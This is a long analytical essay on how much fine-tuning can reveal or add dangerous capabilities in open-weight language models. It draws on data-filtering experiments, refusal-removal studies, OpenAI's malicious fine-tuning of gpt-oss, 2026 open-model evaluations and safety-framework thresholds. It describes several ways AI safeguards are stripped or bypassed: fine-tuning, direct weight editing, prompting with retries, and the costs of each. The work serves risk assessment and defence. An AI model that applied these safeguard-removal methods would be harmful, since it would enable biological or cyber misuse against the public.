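|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter (classifier used on the final-stage text) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | |

The filtered models do about as well as guessing when the answer options are hidden and better than guessing when they are visible, either because some knowledge got past the filter or because the remaining questions still contain clues. The unfiltered model isn't strong either. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used open model of similar size, scores 64.6% and 46.3% on the same two tests. The filter removed some knowledge, but not much, because the models wouldn't have learned much of it anyway.

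The researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP had collected on the relevant topics. Two passes through the papers came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. They report that the models remained substantially resistant throughout, lasting more than ten times longer than the best safeguards that developers can add after pretraining. Those safeguards usually fail within a few dozen to a few hundred steps. A filtered model can gain some of the missing knowledge during the attack and still count as resistant, so the result doesn't mean that 10,000 steps taught it nothing.

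A simpler experiment in the same paper distinguishes hidden knowledge from absent knowledge more clearly. O'Brien and colleagues took models that had learned the biology and applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations when a hazardous topic comes up. They then fine-tuned these models and the filtered ones on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles can't have taught the circuit-broken models virology, so those models must have known it already. Fine-tuning can therefore recover a hidden capability even when the training data is about something else.

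The main result is limited to one subject and one model size, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that other attacks would do better than theirs. Test scores can also change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. When the researchers trained filtered models on documents full of deliberately false biology, the scores often went up. Training on multiple-choice questions, after the filter had removed any with hazardous biology, raised the scores of both filtered and unfiltered models by about two points. A small gain during an attack could have a similar cause.

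### Pricing the attack

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. For the attack on the filtered models, that gives

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^8) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. An H100, the type of chip on which O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models, can do at most 989 trillion of these a second. At 40% of that rate the job takes just under nine hours. If renting the chip costs $3 an hour, which is an assumed price, the bill is about $26. The researchers' own runs were less efficient and took about 17 hours on two H200s, a related chip, which would come to about $100 at the same price. The attack used about one 1,800th of the computation of the original training, since it covered 305 million tokens instead of 550 billion.

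Recovering a hidden ability takes even less computation. Fine-tuning a model with seven billion parameters 100 times on a single worked example of 1,000 tokens takes $4.2 \times 10^{15}$ operations by the same formula, or about eleven seconds on an H100. The longer attack needs roughly 3,000 times as much computation, but this makes no practical difference when it costs only $100. The claim that both routes are cheap therefore holds for computing costs at this model size. For a model 100 times larger, training on the same 300 million tokens would cost between $2,600 and $10,000 and would need many chips working together. A well-funded group could easily afford that, but it would deter many hobbyists.

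If the attack left the filtered models less capable than the unfiltered one, fully restoring the capability with the same papers and method would cost more than $100. The extra computing would probably not cost much, because someone who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands. An attack could also cost less than $100, since better-chosen documents might achieve the same result with fewer tokens.

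O'Brien and colleagues think the documents are the more likely bottleneck. Building the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000. From this they estimate that a good fine-tuning set might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert work. A $50,000 set would cost about 500 times as much as the computing.

An attacker's actual cost could be higher or lower than that estimate. The papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so their text already existed, and part of the $200,000 paid for writing test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. But the papers are a fairly harmless stand-in for truly hazardous material, which someone able to recognise it would have to assemble. Such people are scarcer than people who can run a training script. O'Brien and colleagues add that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such a data set relates to what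 a model learns from it.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

Text in a prompt can also confer a capability, without fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on threat-related biology, each with an answer that a non-expert could find in the abstract. They tested their models on each question twice, once alone and once with the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. The filter had kept out the facts but left the general ability to read a passage and use its contents.

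This shows nothing about what the filtered models could do beforehand. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt elicits it, and they exclude prompts that supply the capability themselves. For example, asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. By that standard, the abstract conferred the capability without changing any weights, and the only effort required was finding the right paper.

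So when a fact sits in one findable document, an absent capability can take about as little effort to obtain as a hidden one. But O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person who can find the passage can also read it, so the model may add little. The method gets harder as the number of facts grows. The 24,453 papers average about 6,200 tokens each, three times the 2,048 tokens that these models handle at once. Many newer models accept far longer inputs, but a person or search tool still has to pick the papers. For a synthesis that depends on a hundred scattered facts, finding the passages could be most of the work.

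Circuit breaking had the opposite strengths. It failed quickly under fine-tuning, but it made models, including filtered ones, worse at using a passage in the prompt. None of the tested models, including those that combined the two defences, resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

### Counting the difference in bits

Steps and dollars depend on hardware, prices and the size of the model. Excess description length, the measure from Donoway and colleagues introduced in the previous section, measures the difference in information instead. It is the sum, over the training examples, of how much the model's loss at that point in training exceeds the finished model's loss.

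Donoway and colleagues explain excess description length with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, in a code that uses fewer bits for answers the model rates as more probable. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way, so Bob ends up with the trained model although Alice never sent him any weights. The excess description length is the number of bits in her whole message, minus the number she would need to send the same number of new answers using the trained model.

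Some invented numbers show how far apart the two routes can be. Say that a model's loss starts 1.8 bits per example above its final level. If the capability is hidden and the excess disappears after 10 examples, the total is 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. If the capability is absent and the excess falls in a straight line to zero over 10,000 examples, the average excess is 0.9 bits and the total is 9,000. An evaluator who stopped training at different points would get these results:

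| Training examples | Hidden: total bits | Hidden: bits per example | Absent: total bits | Absent: bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 1.8 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 0.018 | 90 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 0.0018 | 9,000 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 18 | 0.00018 | 9,000 | 0.09 |

The total for the absent capability is only 90 bits after 1,000 examples because the comparison is with the model at that point, a tenth of the way through its improvement. The amounts per example follow the two patterns from the previous section. An evaluator could notice the rise for the absent capability after 1,000 examples, long before training produced anything dangerous.

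Measuring information in bits also helps explain why MMLU needed so many more examples than programming in the password experiments. In an idealised case that Donoway and colleagues work through, an answer can add no more to the total than the information it contains. A choice among four letters contains at most two bits, while a page of working code can contain hundreds.

Donoway and colleagues report that the two patterns held in models with one to fourteen billion parameters, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. They also tested what causes the difference, and found that first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation, turned a teaching task into an eliciting one and cut the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, extends the finding to science questions, reading comprehension and following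 instructions. Absent capabilities therefore vary widely in how much teaching they require. A model whose training data was filtered to remove one area of chemistry may need far less than a model trained on no chemistry at all.

The measure has two more weaknesses when used to judge danger. First, a rule that helps on only a small share of the test questions adds little to the expected improvement. If learning a hazardous procedure saves two bits on one question in a thousand, it adds 0.002 bits per example, which an evaluator with a broad biology test would never notice. The test therefore has to concentrate on the capability of concern. Second, a model may just be learning how to format its answers early in training. The amount per example then falls for a while, as it would for a hidden capability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

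Above all, a number of bits can't be converted into a cost in money. The 9,000 bits in the example would fit into fewer than two hundred words of plain text. The cost of obtaining those words depends on whether they are in a textbook or known only to a few specialists, which can't be determined from the loss curve.

### Where the costs come apart

The difference in effort between revealing a capability and conferring one depends heavily on the kind of capability. There is hardly any difference for tone and willingness, such as writing abuse or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of which had been trained only on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. After about 1,200 steps of fine-tuning on 3,900 examples, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. The researchers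 argue that such behaviour needs no precise information, while scientific facts come from a small part of the training text and a model can't guess them.

For simple skills, a hidden capability and an absent one take similarly little effort to obtain in practice. The model that had never been trained on plot twists needed about ten times as many steps to reach a middling level as the models in which the skill had been suppressed, but that was still very few steps.

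The gap is large for broad, specialised knowledge, where a task draws on many separate facts and few people can tell good sources from bad. A hidden capability of this kind may need only one worked example, or training text on another subject, while an absent one needs thousands of well-chosen documents. Whether this affects risk depends on who is trying. Needing tens of thousands of dollars and a few months of an expert's time would stop most lone individuals, but a state laboratory with its own virologists could easily supply both. The previous section's invented chances of a cheap route, 0.6 for a latent capability and 0.1 for an absent one, are therefore reasonable for an evaluator worried about amateurs and specialised biology. For toxic text, or for a fact anyone can look up and paste into a prompt, the two chances should be nearly equal.

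It is harder to estimate how much training a model would need to learn hacking or the planning of long laboratory work, because the filtering experiments tested factual recall. Much of hacking is ordinary programming, which no developer would want to filter out. If the finding about related skills carries over, a model that could program well but had never read about hacking would need much less training to learn it than a model that had never read about virology would need to learn virology.

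## Comparing open-weight models before and after fine-tuning

Someone who can afford to fine-tune one open-weight model for misuse can usually afford to fine-tune another, so the risk that a new release adds depends on what people could already make from existing models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for assessing this marginal risk relative to closed models and older technology such as web search.

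Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The assessor names a threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. Next the assessor looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a model that gives accurate facts about a pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six of the studies incomplete. They judged those six insufficient to show added risk, without calling them wrong.

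Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases in early 2024. They judged that open models added little to the risk of automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share the result with people who lack the skill to fine-tune. An image model never trained on images of a private individual's face has no latent ability to draw it, so the fine-tuning confers the capability. Kapoor and colleagues still count the harm towards the risk of open models, as one should on the idleness view.

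The assessor still has to choose a baseline, which may be the present situation or a hypothetical one, such as offering the same model only through the developer's servers. The assessor must also choose whether to compare the models as released, with their refusals removed, or after further training in the dangerous subject.

### Removing the refusals

Comparing models as released mostly measures how often they refuse. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They recorded each model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test from the previous section, and the share of openly harmful biology questions it agreed to answer. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of what they call effective dangerous capability. The "safety gap" is the difference in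 this measure between a released model and the same model without its safeguards.

The safeguards were removed either by fine-tuning the models, in one case on just 51 examples, or by editing the weights directly without training. Accuracy for the Llama models ranged from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and hardly changed after the safeguards were removed. But most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the harmful questions, while the modified ones answered up to 95%.

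Multiplying these figures shows why the gap grows with size. At 5% compliance, the smallest and largest Llama models would score 0.03 and 0.04. At 95%, they would score 0.52 and 0.81. Someone who compared the two as released would therefore learn almost nothing about which is more dangerous to publish. The difference in knowledge was already there, and removing the refusals revealed it. Dombrowski and colleagues could measure it even in models that refuse, because they counted the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

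The measure is crude, and even a model that knew no biology would score about 0.25 by guessing if it complied with every request. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that the measure may overstate the danger if models are worse at answering harmful questions than the harmless ones in the test. They also studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

The method of removing refusals also affects how well the model answers other questions. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while direct editing left quality about the same. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test did not show this loss. An evaluator who uses only fine-tuning could therefore underestimate what a more careful adversary would get from the same weights.

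### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Removing refusals shows what a model can already do, but not how much capability an adversary could add. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how much through malicious fine-tuning in biology and hacking, using gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work.

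They assumed an adversary who knows how to train models, can collect specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but who could not build a model of this quality from scratch. That budget is at least ten thousand times the roughly $100 of computing needed for the attack on the filtered models in the previous section.

They fine-tuned the model in two ways. First, they trained it to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its performance on general tests. Second, they trained it to improve its abilities in the dangerous subject, giving it a web browser for biology and both a browser and a computer terminal for hacking. They compared the results with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold. In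 biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

On four internal biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 once, by a single point, and scored below it on the other three. One test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model had scored zero on it because it refused, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that skill. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

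Training in hacking improved gpt-oss less. On the hardest set of competition exercises, the gain was within the margin of error, and gpt-oss remained below o3. None of the models, including o3, solved any of the simulated networks without hints. An adversary could also spend money on repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that about 367 attempts per exercise would be enough to solve 75% of the hardest exercises at least once. They think a well-funded group searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but that the number would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

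Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. Neither helped much with hacking, because the released model had never refused the hacking tests and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches.

On this account, most of the gain in biology came from removing the refusals, which revealed what the model already knew, and from the browser, which supplied facts while the model was running, much as an abstract in the prompt did for the filtered models. Fine-tuning also seems to have conferred some capability, since the researchers say that the model's biological capabilities increased too.

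Wallace and colleagues found another sign that gpt-oss was missing little biology knowledge to begin with. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the model's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount drawn from several biology-related data sets. It had not cut the biology data in this way for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet when the researchers removed o4-mini's refusals, it did no better in biology than gpt-oss. They suggest that an adversary may therefore not gain much quickly by training on more biology text. But they did not try restoring the filtered documents, and they list this as one reason their estimate could be too low.

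Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the malicious fine-tuning or tools they gave gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimate how dangerous those models could become. This may make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it is, so when a rival scores higher despite the disadvantage, Wallace and colleagues are more confident that it is more capable.

The comparison with o3 may instead understate how much a person gains from an open model. The biology tests used a version of o3 trained not to refuse, as an upper bound on what someone could get from the public version by clever prompting. A person who gets less than that from the public version gains more from an open model.

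### Choosing the comparison

A hypothetical example shows how much the missing training could matter. Suppose a new model scores 5 on a test of hazardous biology as released, 55 with its refusals removed, and 60 after further training in the subject. The best older open model, which rarely refuses, scores 50 as released, 50 with its refusals removed, and 58 after the same further training.

| Versions compared | New model | Old model | Points added by the release |
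|---|---|---|---|
| Both as released | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| New model trained, old model as released | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Both with refusals removed | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Both trained | 60 | 58 | 2 |

A developer who compared the models as released would conclude that the new one adds nothing. OpenAI's design, which compared a fine-tuned model with rival models that had not been fine-tuned, would give an increase of 10.

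To choose between these figures, we have to say who the adversary is and what he can do to each model. Let $s(m, b)$ be the best score that someone with budget $b$ can get out of model $m$, and let $M$ be the set of models he can already use. The release then adds

$$\Delta(b) = \max\left(0,\; s(\text{new}, b) - \max_{m \in M} s(m, b)\right)$$

An amateur who can remove refusals, or download a copy with refusals already removed, gains 5 points. A group that can afford the further training gains 2. The figure of 10 is right only in special cases, such as when the old model was closed, so nobody outside the company could train it freely. Another is when someone trains the new model and uploads the result, but nobody had done so for the old one. The amateur would then go from 50 to 60.

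Training added 8 points to the old model and 5 to the new one, so the adversary's data helped both. If people can give the capability to any decent base model equally well, a new release adds little, because they are limited by the data and the skill to use it. Attributing all 60 points to the new model would ignore what the adversary supplied and what the old model could have done with the same data.

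But if the old model had reached only 51 after the same training, the release would have added 9 points. A likely explanation is that the new model had knowledge or related skills that the training could draw on and that the old model lacked. People who think the distinction matters can point to this case, because the added risk comes from what was in the weights before the adversary fine-tuned them.

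A defender of the idleness view can accept both cases. The formula includes the budget and the resulting scores, but not whether the training revealed or conferred the capability. An evaluator who treats every model the same way will find 2 points in one case and 9 in the other without having to determine which occurred. This reply succeeds if the evaluator can carry out the comparison in full.

Comparing models after fine-tuning takes a great deal of training in practice. The evaluator has to fine-tune every serious rival at every budget of concern, and Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to do this for all the models in their comparison. A developer that spends the same amount on each model can still underestimate what someone who had studied a rival could get from it, because the training method the developer refined on its own model may suit the rival badly.

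An evaluator who can't fine-tune the rival models has to predict how they would respond to fine-tuning, and it helps to know where the gain came from. In OpenAI's study, refusals had a large effect on only one of the four internal biology tests, and on that test the researchers had already got around the rivals' refusals with special prompts and repeated attempts. Removing those refusals by training would probably have added little. Browsing might have added more, but DeepSeek already had a browser in the outside tests.

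The remaining change, further training in biology, seems to have contributed less to gpt-oss than the others did, which suggests that the rivals would also have gained only modestly from it. This prediction is weaker for a rival that had received less training of this kind before release, since it might have more left to gain. Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic general improvement in gpt-oss because OpenAI had already trained it so extensively. The total gain alone would not support these inferences.

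### When the baseline moves

Each open release adds to what adversaries already have when the next model comes out. If ten successive models each add 2 points to the best score a well-funded group can reach, that score could rise from 58 to 78, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model added very little. Wallace and colleagues, who judged the added risk of gpt-oss to be small, caution that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any clear jump, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

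Kapoor and colleagues' steps on defences are also relevant here. A score twenty points higher matters less if hospitals, software companies and police have used the intervening time to prepare, and a developer who looks only at the latest rival's score will not learn whether they have done so.

### Open models released in 2026

Dombrowski and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that they knew of no evaluations in which Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tried to remove the safeguards from their open models. The tests of several leading open models from 2026 still do not go as far as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss.

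The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures how far open models trail the best closed ones at hacking. On short tasks that each test a specific skill, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, which a model must attack from start to finish, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

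Refusals hardly affected these results. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model tested, refused a few tasks but complied after a small number of retries. In effect, AISI compared the models with their refusals removed but without further training in hacking. AISI did not tailor its elicitation to these models, so it says the results probably slightly understate the models' maximum capability.

Whether "slightly" is right depends on what limits the models. AISI could not tell whether they stalled on the networks because they lacked hacking ability or because they could not sustain a long plan. If planning is the limit, training on hacking exercises may help them as little as it helped gpt-oss. But results from one model released in August 2025 are weak evidence about its successors, and specialised training might help a model more once it has overcome those general weaknesses.

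AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) first appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. The testers used a hosted version and do not mention fine-tuning. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The main benchmark asks models to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average for the leading American models on that benchmark.

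| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on browser flaws | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it has initial access, though the simulated network had no active defenders.

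The testers had switched off the external safeguards on the American models, and the public cannot use those models in that state, so the wide gap in the table does not mean that publishing K3's weights added little risk. For someone whom the safeguards keep out, the better comparison is with GLM-5.2, the most capable open model at hacking only a month earlier. K3 beat it by 8 percentage points on one test and 6 steps on the other. These figures do not show whether the same training would widen or close that difference.

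Meta used marginal risk more explicitly for Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters that it released in August 2026. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a repost of Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card*, lists the model's scores beside those of Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, two open models of similar size, and those of the larger Kimi K3.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
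|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology questions | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Laboratory protocols | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Meta reasoned that releasing Glimmer was unlikely to materially enable new threats, because it was about as capable as other models its size and weaker than larger open models. Meta inferred that Glimmer's hacking risk was moderate or lower because Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, another Meta model that had received the same rating. The card reports no results for a version of Glimmer fine-tuned to be dangerous.

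Both inferences assume that the models would rank the same after an adversary had trained them, but a weaker model can gain more from training, as the old model did in the invented example. Meta also designed Glimmer to run on consumer hardware, so an amateur who could never afford to fine-tune Kimi K3 might manage to fine-tune Glimmer. For that amateur, the two models of similar size are better baselines than K3. Glimmer beats both of them at laboratory protocols, by 4.4 points in the closer case.

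Moonshot has since tried to limit the hacking ability of an open model. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (October 2026), the company removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept its general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November and said it aimed not to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release.

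That aim sets a generous baseline because the absolute frontier includes closed models. K3 led GLM-5.2 in July, and K3.1 Pro outperformed K3 on Moonshot's test even after the filtering. K3.1 Pro could therefore extend what people can do with open weights while remaining well behind the best closed models.

Moonshot's two scores also describe the models before anyone else has trained them. A downloader can fine-tune K3.1 Pro on hacking exercises, and the coding skills that Moonshot kept may shorten the training. If a few hundred dollars of training removed the difference, the filtering would offer little protection against anyone with modest skills. If most of the difference remained after a million dollars of training, the filtering would have made the release safer even against a well-funded group. Moonshot has both versions, so it could give each the same training and publish how much of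 the 9.5-point difference remains.

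## How much fine-tuning a capability threshold should count

A developer that has measured what fine-tuning adds to a model still has to decide how much of that gain to count when assessing the model's risk. Many AI companies make this kind of decision by testing new models against capability thresholds set in advance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, surveys the safety policies of twelve companies. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities when testing it.

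OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a Critical threshold above the High threshold described in the previous section. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

OpenAI lists three safeguards against malicious users: refusals that withstand clever prompting, monitoring that catches misuse, and access limited to people it trusts. None of these works once the weights are published, because downloaders can remove the refusals and run the model unmonitored, and the developer can't choose who they are. For an open-weight model, a threshold therefore matters mainly for deciding whether to publish the weights.

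### Why a threshold needs a limit on fine-tuning

If a developer promised not to publish any model that fine-tuning could bring to the danger level, it could publish almost no models. Enough training on virology papers would raise almost any model's virology score, perhaps even that of a model that had seen the same papers in pretraining.

Part of the rise may be illusory. A model trained on material close to the test can get better at the test without becoming more useful to someone making a weapon, and an evaluator can check for this by asking questions of a different kind. Real gains cause a deeper difficulty. In the notation of the previous section, $s(m, b)$ is the best score that someone with budget $b$ can get out of model $m$. Let $T$ be the score at which a model counts as dangerous. The promise covers every model for which $s(m, b) \ge T$ at some budget, however large. But someone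 with an unlimited budget could throw the weights away and train a new model from scratch, so

$$\lim_{b \to \infty} s(m, b) = s^*$$

where $s^*$ is the best score that current methods can reach at any price. It is the same for every $m$. If $s^*$ is above $T$, even a file of random numbers crosses the threshold, and the test measures the resources of the person doing the training.

### What the frameworks in force require

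OpenAI's framework can be compared with three other documents: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the four, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said it was still the foundation of its approach.

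| Framework | Operative words on elicitation | Does it name fine-tuning? | Does it assume an adversary with the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | What an adversary "could extract from the deployment candidate model" | Yes, "if the weights will be released" | Yes, for open releases |
| Google DeepMind | "systems that will likely be produced with the model" | Not in this passage, which mentions "other augmentations" | Yes, in its rules on security |
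| Anthropic | None in the current version | No | Yes, someone with "stolen or modified model weights" |
| EU Code, as METR quotes it | "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" | Yes | Yes, in security duties that end on public release |

OpenAI ties the amount of elicitation to the adversary most directly. Its evaluators test a version of the model that rarely refuses, give it the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and add fine-tuning if outsiders will get the weights. OpenAI also treats releasing an existing model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment. It doesn't specify how much money to spend on elicitation, which depends on its threat model, its account of who might do the harm and how.

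Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm by a foreseeable path. Its evaluators also consider the systems that people will probably build with the model. DeepMind acknowledges that releasing the weights may allow people to remove any safeguard. But it may still publish the weights of a model that crosses a threshold if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

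The Code requires evaluators to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, which means failing to bring out everything a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers must protect a model against theft until they publish or retire it. That protection ends once the weights are public, so the case for an open release depends heavily on the evaluations done before it.

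Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules on elicitation. Its first policy, in 2023, called for using 1% of compute on elicitation. The 2024 version replaced this figure with a general requirement to match potential adversaries' efforts. Under the version in force in 2025, which METR quotes, researchers were to assume that someone might steal the weights and to consider what fine-tuning would add. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, omits that instruction. Anthropic now commits to publishing evidence about its models' capabilities in regular risk reports, and says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

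The current policy does, however, describe its adversaries in some detail. One threshold concerns helping individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns new weapons, for which Anthropic has in mind a team with "millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhDs. These descriptions could also serve as elicitation budgets, although Anthropic doesn't use them that way.

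### Two rules and three models

A threshold could limit the fine-tuning it counts with either a possession rule or a budget rule. Under a possession rule, a model crosses the threshold only if it already has the dangerous capability, even if fine-tuning is needed to reveal it. Under a budget rule, a model crosses the threshold if someone could bring it to the danger level within a stated elicitation budget, whether doing so reveals the capability or adds it. Words like "possess" and "extract" suggest a possession rule, but OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss was closer to a budget rule, since the researchers counted whatever their training added.

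X, Y and Z are hypothetical models. Fine-tuning X to the danger level costs $500, and fine-tuning Y to that level costs $200,000. Z reaches it only after training on hazardous data that is not public. We can't apply the possession rule to X or Y without knowing whether the capability was latent or absent before fine-tuning, so the table covers each case separately.

| Model | Capability before fine-tuning | Possession rule | Budget of $1,000 | Budget of $1 million |
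|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Latent | Over | Over | Over |
| X | Absent | Under | Over | Over |
| Y | Latent | Over | Under | Over |
| Y | Absent | Under | Under | Over |
| Z | Absent | Under | Under | Under, unless the budget includes the data |

The possession rule is wrong about the X that lacks the capability, and the idleness view is right. A specialist may have already posted a good set of training examples, so that the rest of the work costs $500. Almost anyone could then have a dangerous model within days, even though the original weights contained no knowledge of chemistry.

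Whether Y crosses a threshold depends heavily on the fine-tuning budget assumed. For an open release, that budget should be the largest sum that anyone likely to share the result would spend. This holds even for a threshold concerned with novices, few of whom could spend more than $1,000, because they can download a version of Y that someone richer has trained and shared. The budget could therefore be far more than $1,000, but still well short of $1 million, since most people with $200,000 to spend on a weapon have reasons not to share the result.

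Z shows that a fine-tuning budget has to list data and skill separately from money. A group without the data cannot bring Z to the danger level for $1 million, while a state laboratory that holds the data might do it for a few thousand dollars of computing. Some companies already do something similar. Under a policy quoted by METR, Meta considers a threat actor's access to computing, restricted materials and laboratories as well as monetary costs.

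A company may be unable to test Z because it doesn't have the data either. OpenAI gives a similar problem as a reason for not yet setting a nuclear threshold. Much of the relevant expertise is secret, and the company says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A government laboratory could run the test on Z. Without that test, the developer has to guess how likely the data is to leak. A leak would turn Z into something like X for everyone who had downloaded it.

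### Whether a budget makes the distinction redundant

The budget rule gives better verdicts on X, and an evaluator can apply it without asking where a capability came from. The evaluator fine-tunes the model using the full budget, then compares its score with the threshold. If that were always possible, a defender of the idleness view could reasonably conclude that the distinction between revealing and conferring is irrelevant to thresholds.

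Evaluators can match an adversary's fine-tuning budget if it is $1,000. Matching a $1 million budget would require spending that much on every model in every dangerous subject, as effectively as the most skilled adversary would. Evaluators usually spend less and extrapolate. METR quotes Microsoft's commitment that the resources used for elicitation "should be extrapolated out" to those of the actors in Microsoft's threat models. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar phrase.

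How to extrapolate depends on what the fine-tuning has been doing. Suppose the danger level is a score of 60 and an evaluator has spent up to $20,000 on a model. The score was 20 after $200 of training, 25 after $2,000 and 30 after $20,000, a gain of 5 points for every tenfold increase. An adversary with $1 million has 50 times the evaluator's budget, and since $\log_{10} 50 \approx 1.7$, the trend predicts

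$$30 + 5 \times 1.7 = 38.5$$

This is well under 60. The prediction is fairly reliable if the model lacked the capability and each batch of training taught it a little more. But if the model already had the capability, the score of 30 may only show that the evaluator hasn't found the right method. A better-chosen set of examples could then raise the score to 70 for a few hundred dollars, a jump that the trend line would not have shown.

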